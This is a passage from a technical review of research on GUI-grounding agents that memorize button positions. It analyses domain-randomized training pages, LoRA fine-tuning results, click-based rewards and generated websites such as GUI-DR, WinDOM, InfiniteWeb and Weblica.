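|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1040, 620) to (1160, 660) | 14 px | "Click on the button to the right of 'Cancel'" | Hits Submit |
| Restyled, buttons swapped | (890, 620) to (1010, 660) | 14 px | "Click on the button to the left of 'Cancel'" | Hits Cancel |
| 70% zoom | (728, 434) to (812, 462) | 9.8 px | "Click on the button to the right of 'Cancel'" | Misses |
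| Smaller text | (1040, 620) to (1160, 660) | 11.2 px | "Click on the button to the right of 'Cancel'" | Hits Submit |

Only two of these versions penalize a remembered position. The restyled version does so only if the shuffle moves the target, and it may not move a link or a text field. *Domain Randomization for Computer Control*, the blog post by Wang, Sikka and colleagues that introduced GUI-DR, describes a script that also removes elements from pages, but the published algorithm has no such step.

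A larger grounding model, Holo2-30B-A3B, then filters the training items by rejection sampling, which presumably means that the script discards the items Holo2 gets wrong. This removes broken pages and mislabeled targets, but also correct but difficult items. Holo2 hits only 66.1% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. If it also favors usual positions, the filter discards the screens whose moved buttons would have done the most to correct that habit in the model being trained. Wang and colleagues don't report how many items the filter rejected, or how often the target had moved in the items it kept.

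### Six training runs

Rank-8 LoRA made 0.042% of UI-TARS-1.5's weights trainable, about 3 million out of 7 billion. Three of the runs used 6,500 altered pages each. One set had only restyled pages, another had smaller-text and zoomed pages, and the last mixed all three kinds. A larger set of 24,935 items combined one original, five restyled, one smaller-text and one zoomed version of the recorded steps. One run trained on this set for three epochs, and another apparently for one. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained the model on 25,000 unaltered items sampled evenly from five public grounding datasets.

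The table shows hit rates in percent, averaged over direct and relational instructions and over answers with and without written reasoning. The rates for altered pages are calculated from the published counts of answers that got better or worse. The last column shows how many percentage points the hit rate drops with zoom, for direct instructions only.

| Training data | Unaltered pages | 70% zoom | Restyled | Smaller text | Lost to zoom, direct |
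|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 5.6 |
| 6,500 restyled | 63.1 | 57.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 5.8 |
| 6,500 smaller-text and zoomed | 63.1 | 57.2 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 5.8 |
| 6,500 of all three kinds | 63.1 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 5.5 |
| 24,935 altered and original, one epoch | 62.9 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 5.5 |
| 24,935 altered and original, three epochs | 61.4 | 55.6 | 58.9 | 60.0 | 5.9 |
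| 25,000 real | 62.9 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 5.8 |

Testing at 70% zoom lowered the trained models' scores on direct instructions by 5.5 to 5.9 points, about as much as it lowered the untrained model's. Even the model trained on pages at 70% zoom lost 5.8 points. If the loss came from a memorized page scale, training at the new scale should have helped at least a little. The result is less surprising if the loss came from small targets, because training on more small buttons may not make the model's clicks more precise.

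Most of the changes in the first column are too small to interpret. A fall from 63.3% to 63.1% is three answers out of 1,560. Wang and colleagues report two scores for the untrained model, 63.3% and 63.0%, and the gap between them is larger than the effect of training on 6,500 items.

The model from the three-epoch run got about 30 fewer answers right on the unaltered pages, and its accuracy on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2 fell by about 6 points. On zoomed pages, Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2% on direct instructions, and from 34.3% to 29.8% on relational instructions with reasoning. The average over all zoomed pages fell by only 2.2 points, so accuracy must have risen under some other condition.

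### Did the model learn the alterations?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model overfitted. They report that training on real data lowered accuracy evenly across the kinds of test page, while training on synthetic data lowered it most on the alterations the model had been trained on. They take this as a sign that the model had fitted artifacts of the alterations instead of learning to ignore them.

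Their detailed results don't support this. After one epoch, the model trained on altered pages and the model trained on real ones were within 0.2 points of each other on every kind of page. Both fell unevenly, losing more than 2 points on smaller-text pages and less than half a point on zoomed and restyled ones. The smaller runs show no specialization either, since the model trained only on restyled pages and the model trained without any both scored 60.9% on restyled pages. A difference between models could cancel out in these averages, but only if it ran in opposite directions for answers with and without reasoning.

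The reasoning also has a problem, because the test pages came from the same script as the training pages, and a model that had learned the script's artifacts should do better on them.

The three-epoch run fits the claim best. The accuracy it lost to restyling on direct instructions grew from 2.7 to 4.4 points, and five eighths of its training set was restyled pages. But compared with the untrained model, its accuracy fell most on smaller-text pages, which made up only an eighth of that set. Repeating the same examples too often could explain both results. Wang and colleagues would need a three-epoch run on the real data to check this.

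They also report that increasing the data from 6,500 to 25,000 items made the damage worse, but that comparison uses the three-epoch run. After one epoch, the larger set gave 62.9% on unaltered pages and the smaller sets gave 63.1%, so the extra epochs probably did more harm than the extra data.

### Data, capacity or objective

The real examples also failed to help, so the synthetic pages can't be the only problem. Wang and colleagues conclude something similar and blame the training recipe. Their experiment had no positive control, meaning a dataset known to improve this model under the same settings, so it can't show whether the altered pages are ineffective or whether training with these settings would fail with any data.

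The larger GUI-DR set has 24,935 examples, which adds only about 0.14% to the 18.4 million grounding elements that UI-TARS models had already trained on. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) describes a synthesized training set of 4 million examples, 160 times as many, and reports that models trained on it reached state-of-the-art results. This is evidence that synthesized examples can work in large numbers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of varied layouts. A few thousand examples might also be enough if they targeted the right weakness. Wang and colleagues don't state what share of their training items had relational instructions, the kind on which UI-TARS-1.5 had by far the most room to improve.

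Wang and colleagues' main explanation is limited capacity, meaning that a low-rank update can learn only a little and so learns whatever signal is strongest in the training data. The results are consistent with this, but they also fit a learning rate that was too low or training that was too short. Three different sets of 6,500 items produced the same 63.1% on unaltered pages and nearly the same rates elsewhere, so the runs seem to have made one small change that didn't depend on the content of the data. The three-epoch run made the model worse, which shows that the trainable weights could at least change its behavior. Repeating the one-epoch run at rank 64, or with all the weights trainable, would test the capacity explanation directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rank 8 was a conservative choice.

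The training objective is the remaining possible explanation. Wang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning gives no direct signal about how elements relate to each other in space, so a model can learn to produce plausible coordinates without getting better at locating elements. The best evidence for this comes from GTA1, which also started from UI-TARS-1.5 but was trained with reinforcement learning on the same five public collections that Wang and colleagues sampled for their run on real data. On unaltered pages, GTA1 hit 79.3% of targets, while UI-TARS-1.5 hit 62.9% after supervised LoRA on 25,000 examples from those collections. However, the two training runs may also have differed in the amount of data and in how many weights they changed.

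### Relational instructions after each stage of training

Almost all of GTA1's advantage is on relational instructions. For these, the model has to find the named neighbor and then work out which element is above or beside it, so matching a word is not enough. The table gives hit rates on unaltered pages for the three related models.

| Model | Training it adds | Direct instructions | Relational instructions |
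|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General vision-language training | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Training on GUI data | 91.0% | 35.0% |
| GTA1-7B | Reinforcement learning with a click reward | 92.8% | 65.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that supervised training on GUI data made the model better at matching names but worse at spatial reasoning, and that the click reward reversed the decline. If so, GUI fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to how a page is arranged, a change that would encourage layout memorization.

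The same results could come from how the model reads instructions. Most grounding data names or describes the target, and a model trained on millions of such examples may learn to click whatever the instruction mentions. Told to click the button above "Email", it would click "Email". The model that clicked the "First Name" label instead of the text box made a related error. Relational instructions lowered UI-TARS-1.5's score by 63.3 points without written reasoning and by 48.7 points with it, which fits this explanation if spelling out the relation kept the model from clicking the first matching word. Counting how many wrong clicks landed on the named neighbor would help distinguish the two explanations.

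The comparison has other weaknesses. Each step from one model to the next changed the data and the prompt format along with the objective. The middle model may also not be purely supervised. ByteDance has not released the recipe for UI-TARS 1.5, so Wang and colleagues describe it from the recipe for the original UI-TARS. Featherless' *UI TARS 1.5 7B* (2025), a hosting company's listing of the model, attributes its reasoning to reinforcement learning. If that is right, the models with the lowest and highest relational scores were both trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison also includes only one model at each stage, and all three come from the same family.

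Reasoning instead lowered GTA1's accuracy under every condition, including a drop from about 68.5% to 63.1% on relational instructions. GTA1 had learned to answer with coordinates alone, so its reinforcement learning may have taught it that format at the expense of reasoning. The models were also more accurate on "right" instructions than on "left" or "above" ones, whereas most of the models in *GUI-Primitives* did better on "left". This reversal probably depends on where the targets are in each set of screens.

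The relevant measure of layout memorization is how much accuracy a model loses when the page changes, and the click reward did not reduce that loss. GTA1 started with a higher score than UI-TARS-1.5 but lost just as many points under zoom. It had not been trained on pages altered by GUI-DR, so this result doesn't show what a click reward would do with randomized layouts.

### Rewarding a model for spreading its answers

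Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual GUI Agents*, changed the reward itself to discourage what they call over-adaptation to fixed coordinates and element sizes. Their method, GUI-AiF (for "anchoring in flux"), has the model draw four rectangles for each instruction, each one a guess at where the target is. A standard reward first scores every guess against the true rectangle, and the algorithm normalizes the scores within the group, as in GTA1's training. GUI-AiF then adds two bonuses. The first measures how far apart the centers of the guesses are:

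$$\mathcal{R}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert c_i - \bar{c}\rVert^2$$

where $c_i$ is the center of guess $i$, $\bar{c}$ is the average of the centers, and $N$ is 4. On the expense form, two guesses centered on Submit and two on Cancel would each be 75 pixels from the average, which gives 5,625 square pixels. Four identical guesses give 0. The second bonus, $\mathcal{R}_r$, treats each rectangle as a bell-shaped distribution with a matching center and size, and averages the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap, over all pairs of guesses. Guess $i$ then enters the update with the weight

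$$A_i + \alpha\,\mathcal{R}_p + \gamma\,\mathcal{R}_r$$

where $A_i$ is its normalized accuracy score and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the bonuses. Liu and colleagues set them to 15 and 0.5. A further penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of a reference copy, usually the model before the update.

The bonuses reward spread among the guesses whether or not any of them is right. If the four guesses are scattered and equally wrong, their accuracy scores cancel and the positive bonus makes all of them more likely. If a model with a fixed position habit puts all four guesses on the same wrong spot, the accuracy scores and both bonuses are 0, so the reward does not push the model away from that spot. The method can only help a model whose guesses already vary somewhat, because more spread then raises the chance that at least one guess lands on an unexpected target,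 which the accuracy score can reinforce. Liu and colleagues observed that the bonuses tended to fall as the accuracy rewards rose, and describe the two goals as apparently conflicting.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on datasets of phone screens, then desktop screens, then web pages, and tested it on two versions of ScreenSpot. Separately, they trained it on screens of normal resolution, then on screens of up to 4K, and tested it on ScreenSpot-Pro. The table gives the final accuracy. SeeClick and GUI-Actor are supervised methods, and GUI-G² is a reinforcement learning method that uses the standard kind of reward.

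| Method | ScreenSpot-v1 | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 72.1% | 73.6% | 16.1% |
| SeeClick | 66.4% | 65.4% | 16.7% |
| GUI-Actor | 75.0% | 77.9% | not reported |
| GUI-G² | 77.1% | 80.3% | 16.7% |
| GUI-G² with the center bonus only | 76.9% | 80.3% | not reported |
| GUI-G² with the region bonus only | 76.4% | 77.8% | not reported |
| GUI-G² with both bonuses (GUI-AiF) | 81.7% | 83.5% | 19.0% |

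With both bonuses, the model gained between 2.3 and 4.6 points over GUI-G² on each benchmark. The bonuses also added 2 to 3 points to another reinforcement learning baseline on the first two benchmarks. But neither bonus alone improved GUI-G², and the region bonus alone lowered its ScreenSpot-v2 accuracy by 2.5 points. From the results of testing each bonus separately, Liu and colleagues conclude that adapting to new locations matters more than adapting to new sizes. That does little to explain the combined gain, and they don't explain why the bonuses should work only together. They also report no repeated runs, so the differences of a point or two between versions could be due to chance.

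The bonuses helped even without training on the datasets in sequence. After training on the phone data alone, GUI-AiF led GUI-G² by 5.9 points on ScreenSpot-v1, a larger lead than it had at the end. Training on all the data at once gave 81.1% and 83.8% on the first two benchmarks, nearly the same as training in sequence. Reversing the order, so that the phone data came last, gave 79.2% and 81.5%.

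Supervised fine-tuning did badly with SeeClick's method and reasonably well with GUI-Actor's. With SeeClick's method, the model's ScreenSpot-v1 accuracy fell from 72.1% to 42.3% after training on the phone data, and the later data did not fully restore it. GUI-Actor's method ended 2.1 points behind GUI-G² on the same benchmark. GUI-Actor is coordinate-free, meaning the model doesn't write out the click position as digits. The poor results of supervised training may therefore come partly from writing positions as digits, and less from imitation itself.

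GUI-AiF's tests did not measure over-adaptation to fixed coordinates. ScreenSpot uses ordinary screenshots and does not include versions of the same page with the target moved, so the gains could come from better exploration during training even if the model relies on usual positions as much as before. Liu and colleagues list layout changes, dark mode and language changes as shifts they have yet to study. Running their model and GUI-G² on zoomed and shuffled versions of the same pages would show whether the bonuses reduce the losses that remained after training on GUI-DR's data.

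### Combining shuffled pages with a click reward

When a button moves, the main weakness of a click reward is that the model gets no reward if it never clicks the new location. Supervised examples could make up for this because they contain that location. A sensible order would be to use supervised training on shuffled pages until some clicks hit the moved targets, then a click reward on more shuffled pages.

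Wang and colleagues trained on GUI-DR's shuffled pages without a click reward, while GTA1 was trained with a click reward but not on those pages. Testing the combination would take four versions of UI-TARS-1.5, one for each pairing of ordinary or shuffled pages with supervised or reward-based training, all with the same number of training pages and trainable weights. Wang and colleagues propose multi-stage training of this kind as future work. *WinDOM* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues) describes an open question for small grounding models, even without randomized layouts, of how to combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

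## Training on generated websites and simulated screens

GUI-DR alters existing pages, so each training screen keeps the task and most of the text of the original. Other groups use a program or a language model to generate entire interfaces with new content and tasks. If an agent has practiced on hundreds of different shops and booking sites, a position shortcut learned on one should be of little use on the others. Generating interfaces also spares developers from collecting new demonstrations on every version of a site.

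### What the new interfaces vary

*INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases each website on a screenshot of a real page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A language model comes up with 8 to 10 tasks that suit the site's purpose and writes the data and code those tasks need. A vision-language model extracts the screenshot's colors, fonts, spacing and button styles, which the new pages follow.

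*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple, 2026) similarly uses the coding agent Claude Code to write small websites. For each site, the researchers draw one of 1,160 categories (such as a bank or a yoga studio), one of 961 visual styles, and a skill that the site should exercise, such as picking a date.

These random draws matter because language models tend to generate similar sites. Kar and colleagues found that without sampled categories and styles, the generated sites converged on a narrow range of looks and content. If a coding model usually puts Submit at the lower left of a form, an agent trained on thousands of its sites could learn to click there without looking for the button. Sampling a visual style might change the button's color but not its position. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the positions of similar buttons vary across their sites.

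*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents UI-Simulator, in which a language model writes each screen as an accessibility tree, without using a browser. WinDOM, by Chen and colleagues, rearranges windows in an open-source copy of Windows 11 that runs in a browser. Jedi, the set of 4 million examples from *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, combines icons, generated controls and designers' mock-ups of whole screens.

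| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| UI-Simulator | Page content, elements and their order, tasks | The kinds of site, which match those in the test benchmarks |
| WinDOM | Window arrangement, screen size, wallpaper | One desktop and one set of applications |
| InfiniteWeb | Site purpose, tasks, data, visual style | Each task stays within one website |
| Weblica's generated sites | Site category, visual style, skill | The agent's screen, 1,280 by 720 pixels |
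| Jedi | Icons, controls, whole-screen designs | Single screenshots, without tasks of several steps |

When a script alters a page, a researcher can compare the same step before and after the change. Most methods that generate websites or simulate screens change the content, tasks and layout together, so a better test score could come from any of these changes or from more training data.

### Practicing on screens written as text

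To simulate a step, UI-Simulator gives GPT-4o-mini the current screen and an action, such as searching a shop for sneakers. The model summarizes the predicted next screen in a phrase, drafts its contents in prose, and converts the draft into a tree with a role, text and coordinates for each element. Fixed rules handle typing, scrolling and going back. UI-Simulator uses the coordinates to work out which elements are inside the visible window, and no browser draws the page.

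GPT-4o-mini also acts as the agent that explores these screens, then writes a user instruction to match what the agent did. A web trajectory costs about two cents. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,000 web trajectories and Qwen-2.5-7B on about 1,300 phone trajectories. They tested the Llama model on WebArena's 812 tasks and the Qwen model on AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks.

The robustness test shuffled the layouts in both benchmarks but kept the content and the correct solutions. It compared UI-Simulator-F, the version that uses no material from the test sites, with an agent trained on OS-Genesis data, which comes from the test environments.

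| Agent | WebArena | WebArena, shuffled | AndroidWorld | AndroidWorld, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Simulator-F | 6.28% | 5.54% | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| OS-Genesis | 6.16% | 4.43% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

On this evidence, Wang and colleagues claim "significantly better robustness" than agents trained on real interfaces. The web percentages correspond to 51 tasks solved before shuffling and 45 after for UI-Simulator-F, and 50 before and 36 after for OS-Genesis. If the two agents were equally good on shuffled sites and their results were independent, a gap of nine tasks would be about one standard deviation. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, a paired comparison could be more sensitive, but it would require knowing how many tasks each agent gained and lost. On AndroidWorld, OS-Genesis lost 0.4 points, or about half a task.

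Even if the difference on the web is real, varied layouts may not be the reason. The OS-Genesis agent had trained on the sites that the researchers then shuffled, so it could lose the benefit of knowing them, while UI-Simulator-F had never seen those sites. The difference fits the idea that agents memorize particular interfaces, but testing whether varied practice prevents this would require a second UI-Simulator agent, trained on the same number of trajectories with only a few fixed layouts. Both agents read text, so the test concerns the order of elements more than their pixel positions. By contrast, the OS-Genesis agents that kept clicking old positions after a crop in Agent-ScanKit worked from screenshots.

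In a separate comparison that controls for quantity, Wang and colleagues ran the same collection method in the real test environments until they had a similar number of trajectories. The resulting agents scored 4.31% on WebArena and 4.7% on AndroidWorld, below UI-Simulator-F on both. They attribute the gap mainly to limitations of the real environments, where searches returned nothing, some pages required a login, and a handful of user accounts gave nearly identical settings pages. These are differences in content and tasks. They report no score on shuffled layouts for the agents trained in real environments, although that would have been the most useful comparison with UI-Simulator-F.

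Their other ablations also concern tasks. UI-Simulator-R, which draws on a small sample of screens from the test environments, solved 6.40% of WebArena tasks. When the researchers stopped suggesting a goal to the exploring agent at each stage, the score fell to 1.72%, partly because the agent kept choosing the same one or two elements. Another version, UI-Simulator-Grow, picks tasks of medium difficulty and rewrites them, for example by turning a search for running shoes into a search for slippers. The rewriting changes the content but keeps the sequence of actions, so it could strengthen a fixed routine. UI-Simulator-Grow solved 7.14% of the ordinary benchmark, six more tasks than UI-Simulator-R.

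### Rearranging windows on a copied desktop

WinDOM varies the layout more deliberately. A script opens applications in one of six arrangements, such as a single window, a mosaic or a cascade. It also randomly picks a wallpaper and one of four screen sizes, with 1920 by 1080 chosen 60% of the time. The browser provides the exact rectangle of every element. The final set has 54,425 grounding items on 2,013 screenshots, or about 27 per screenshot.

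Moving windows around the screen during training keeps an agent from relying on a button's screen position, but the agent can still rely on the button's position within its window, because the applications themselves don't change. For example, it could learn that the close button is in a window's top right corner and fail on a program that puts it on the left.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small general model, in several ways on the same data. One was ordinary supervised training on target centers. Another was distillation from Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model of the same family, which was given the screenshot and a rough hint of the target's location. The researchers discarded its answers when the click missed and trained the small model to match the rest without the hint. They then added reinforcement learning, starting either early (after 100 supervised steps) or late (after 900).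 The table gives hit rates on held-out WinDOM screens and the average over three benchmarks of real screenshots.

| Training | WinDOM | Real screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 60.9% |
| Supervised | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| Supervised, then early reinforcement | 77.2% | 64.3% |
| Supervised, then late reinforcement | 80.8% | 63.1% |
| Distilled | 76.5% | 65.0% |
| Distilled, then early reinforcement | 76.5% | 66.3% |
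| Distilled, then late reinforcement | 79.7% | 64.4% |

Supervised training raised accuracy on WinDOM by 12.1 points but did not change average accuracy on real screenshots. On ScreenSpot-Pro alone, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 47.1% over 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues call this a memorization signature. Training covered only about 32,000 of the 45,095 items, less than one full pass. But with 27 items per screenshot, each screenshot appeared about 19 times on average, which gave the model many chances to learn those particular screens.

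The model may have memorized where things stand in the six arrangements, the look of Windows 11, or the wording of the generated instructions. The held-out screens come from the same script, so a high score on them could reflect any of these or better grounding. The result shows that varying windows, screen sizes and wallpapers was not enough on its own to make supervised training carry over to real software.

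The reinforcement stage uses a softer reward than the hit-or-miss one:

$$r = 0.1\,b + e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2}$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer is readable and 0 otherwise, $u$ is the click's horizontal distance from the target's center divided by half the target's width, and $v$ is its vertical distance divided by half the target's height. For the 120-by-40-pixel Submit button, a click 70 pixels to the right of center misses the button by 10 pixels and still earns about 0.61. If a redesign moves Submit 600 pixels up, a click at the old position earns only the 0.1 bonus for a readable answer. The softer reward therefore helps a model that clicks slightly beside the target, but does nothing for one that always clicks in a remembered corner.

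Chen and colleagues suggest that starting the click reward early may have worked better because long supervised training makes a model so sure of its answer that its eight sampled clicks nearly coincide. The clicks then earn the same reward and the update vanishes, as it does when every click misses. The training logs showed less varied guesses and more groups with identical rewards in the late-start run, though the researchers don't claim to have ruled out other causes. Training on randomized layouts would have the same problem if supervised training had already fixed the model's habits, so a developer who combines shuffled pages with a click reward should probably switch to the reward early.

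All the trained models in the table used the same corpus, so the differences between their scores come from the training method. No run used fixed windows, a single screen size or a plain background, so the effect of varying them was not measured. Chen and colleagues tested on held-out WinDOM screens and standard benchmarks, but not on altered versions of the same screen. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its average score on the three real-screenshot benchmarks, which makes those averages somewhat optimistic.

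### Whole-screen designs as grounding data

People designed most of the layouts in the Jedi dataset. Some are website and application templates that designers share on Figma, a design platform, and each template records the position, type and often the function of every element. Others are screenshots of real applications, on which a detection model marks the elements. For controls such as sliders, a language model adapts example code from popular component libraries and a browser renders it.

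Fine-tuning on the Jedi dataset raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 25.9% to 36.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 27.3% to 50.9% on OSWorld-G, a benchmark of 564 desktop items introduced with Jedi. Excluding items whose target is absent, the gain on OSWorld-G was smallest in the "layout understanding" category, at 19.0 points, compared with 30.9 for precise actions such as placing a cursor. The layout items require a model to find something within a named part of the screen, such as the close button of a notification bar, but don't test whether it can still find the target when that part moves.

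An ablation with this model comes closer than the others to separating the effect of variety from that of quantity. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* describes runs on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the data, all with the same number of training steps, so a model trained on the 10% sample saw each example about ten times as often as one trained on the full set. Accuracy kept rising with the share of data used, which means distinct examples helped more than repeated ones. Adding a mixture of icons, controls and layouts produced steadier gains than adding more of a single type, such as controls, which gave uneven results.

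But adding more distinct examples also adds new icons, labels and instructions. A test that isolates the effect of layout would use the same number of examples with the same wording in two runs, and draw the screens from ten designs in one and ten thousand in the other. The dataset's evaluation uses standard benchmarks and doesn't include shuffled or restyled versions of a screen.

Jedi also includes 2.6 million examples that pair an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, to teach the model to answer that the target is missing. A model should give the same answer when a button has been blacked out or deleted. After training, each of the two Jedi models gave this answer on 4 of the 54 OSWorld-G items whose target does not exist. A model that clicks even when the target is missing may well fall back on a familiar position, although the benchmark doesn't record where those clicks went.

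### Reinforcement learning in generated websites

InfiniteWeb and Weblica train agents on whole tasks. In InfiniteWeb, the site's code tracks progress, so an agent can earn partial credit. In a newsletter subscription task, an agent gets 0.35 for entering a valid email address and choosing the weekly specials, 0.30 for a matching record in the site's data, and 0.35 for the final confirmation. Zhang and colleagues had UI-TARS-1.5-7B attempt 4,000 generated tasks four times each. This kind of training needs attempts at the same task to earn different rewards, which happened on 767 tasks with partial credit, compared with 174 when only full success counted.

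They then trained the same model on 600 tasks. Its success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop programs, rose from 24.5% to 27.3% after 200 tasks, 29.7% after 400 and 31.4% after 600. The table compares its final scores on three benchmarks with those of a model trained on 600 tasks in websites that Claude Code built, also using GPT-5.

| Training | Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) |
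|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| 600 tasks, Claude Code's sites | 23.7% | 25.2% | 5.1% |
| 600 tasks, InfiniteWeb's sites | 28.7% | 31.4% | 10.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that data quality, not quantity, drives the improvement. The comparison holds the number of tasks fixed, but their results at 200, 400 and 600 tasks suggest that quantity matters too. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because Claude Code's sites averaged 4.9 pages against InfiniteWeb's 12.6 and had less complete and less consistent code. Code quality matters because an agent learns little from practicing on a site with, for example, a broken checkout, even if the site's appearance varies.

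The number of layouts in the training set is uncertain too. At 8 to 10 tasks per site, 600 tasks would need only 60 to 75 sites, but a cost estimate in the same work is for 600 websites. To isolate the effect of visual variety, an experimenter could rebuild the same sites and tasks from a single design image and train a second agent on them. In their ablations, Zhang and colleagues instead removed the automatic code tests or used a weaker language model, and they scored the websites rather than the agents.

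The examples that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail suggest that the agent learned general habits. When asked to change VS Code's language to Arabic, the untrained model paged through the list, concluded that Arabic wasn't there, and stopped after five steps. The trained model typed the name, scrolled, tried again and found it. In other tasks, the trained model finished an installation that the untrained one abandoned, or avoided repeating a completed action. These habits would help in any interface, including one with moved buttons, but they aren't evidence that the model had stopped relying on usual positions. All three benchmarks use ordinary interfaces, without paired versions of the same screen.

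GUI-DR produced no gain, but the cause is unlikely to be that UI-TARS-1.5 can't learn from synthetic pages, since InfiniteWeb improved the same model. The two projects differ in nearly everything else. GUI-DR used supervised training on single clicks with a rank-8 LoRA, while InfiniteWeb rewarded whole tasks. Running the GUI-DR benchmark on the InfiniteWeb model would show whether training on generated sites also reduced the losses from zoom and restyling.

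In a larger study at Apple, Kar and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 51,700 successful trajectories and then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks, half in generated sites and half in recordings of real ones. The recordings replay a site's stored network traffic, so the site keeps its real appearance and does not change. On Online-Mind2Web, the model's success rate rose from 28.6% to 39.2%, with 30 steps allowed per task. On 500 tasks in 250 unseen generated sites, it rose from 56.9% to 70.6%.

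Training on either kind of environment alone improved the model substantially, and training on generated sites worked better than training on recordings on most of the four benchmarks. This is evidence that generated sites can replace real ones in training. It doesn't isolate the effect of visual variety, because the generated sites also contain different tasks and target particular skills. The success of sites written by Claude Code also suggests that the poor result in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was specific to their setup. Apple's researchers used a different underlying model (Opus 4.5), had it check its own pages with screenshots, and trained on many more tasks.

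Three of the four benchmarks use live websites, and the fourth uses unseen generated sites. The generated sites share their styles and categories with the training sites, so testing on them would not reveal a habit that the generator introduced. Testing on the live sites would, but they don't show the same task in two layouts. *WebGym* (Bai and Taymanov, 2026) has the same limit, although it avoids generated pages. It collected nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites and tested its agent only on sites not seen in training. An agent could do well on new sites because they follow the usual conventions, with search at the top and the cart at the right, and still fail when a familiar site moves its cart to the left.
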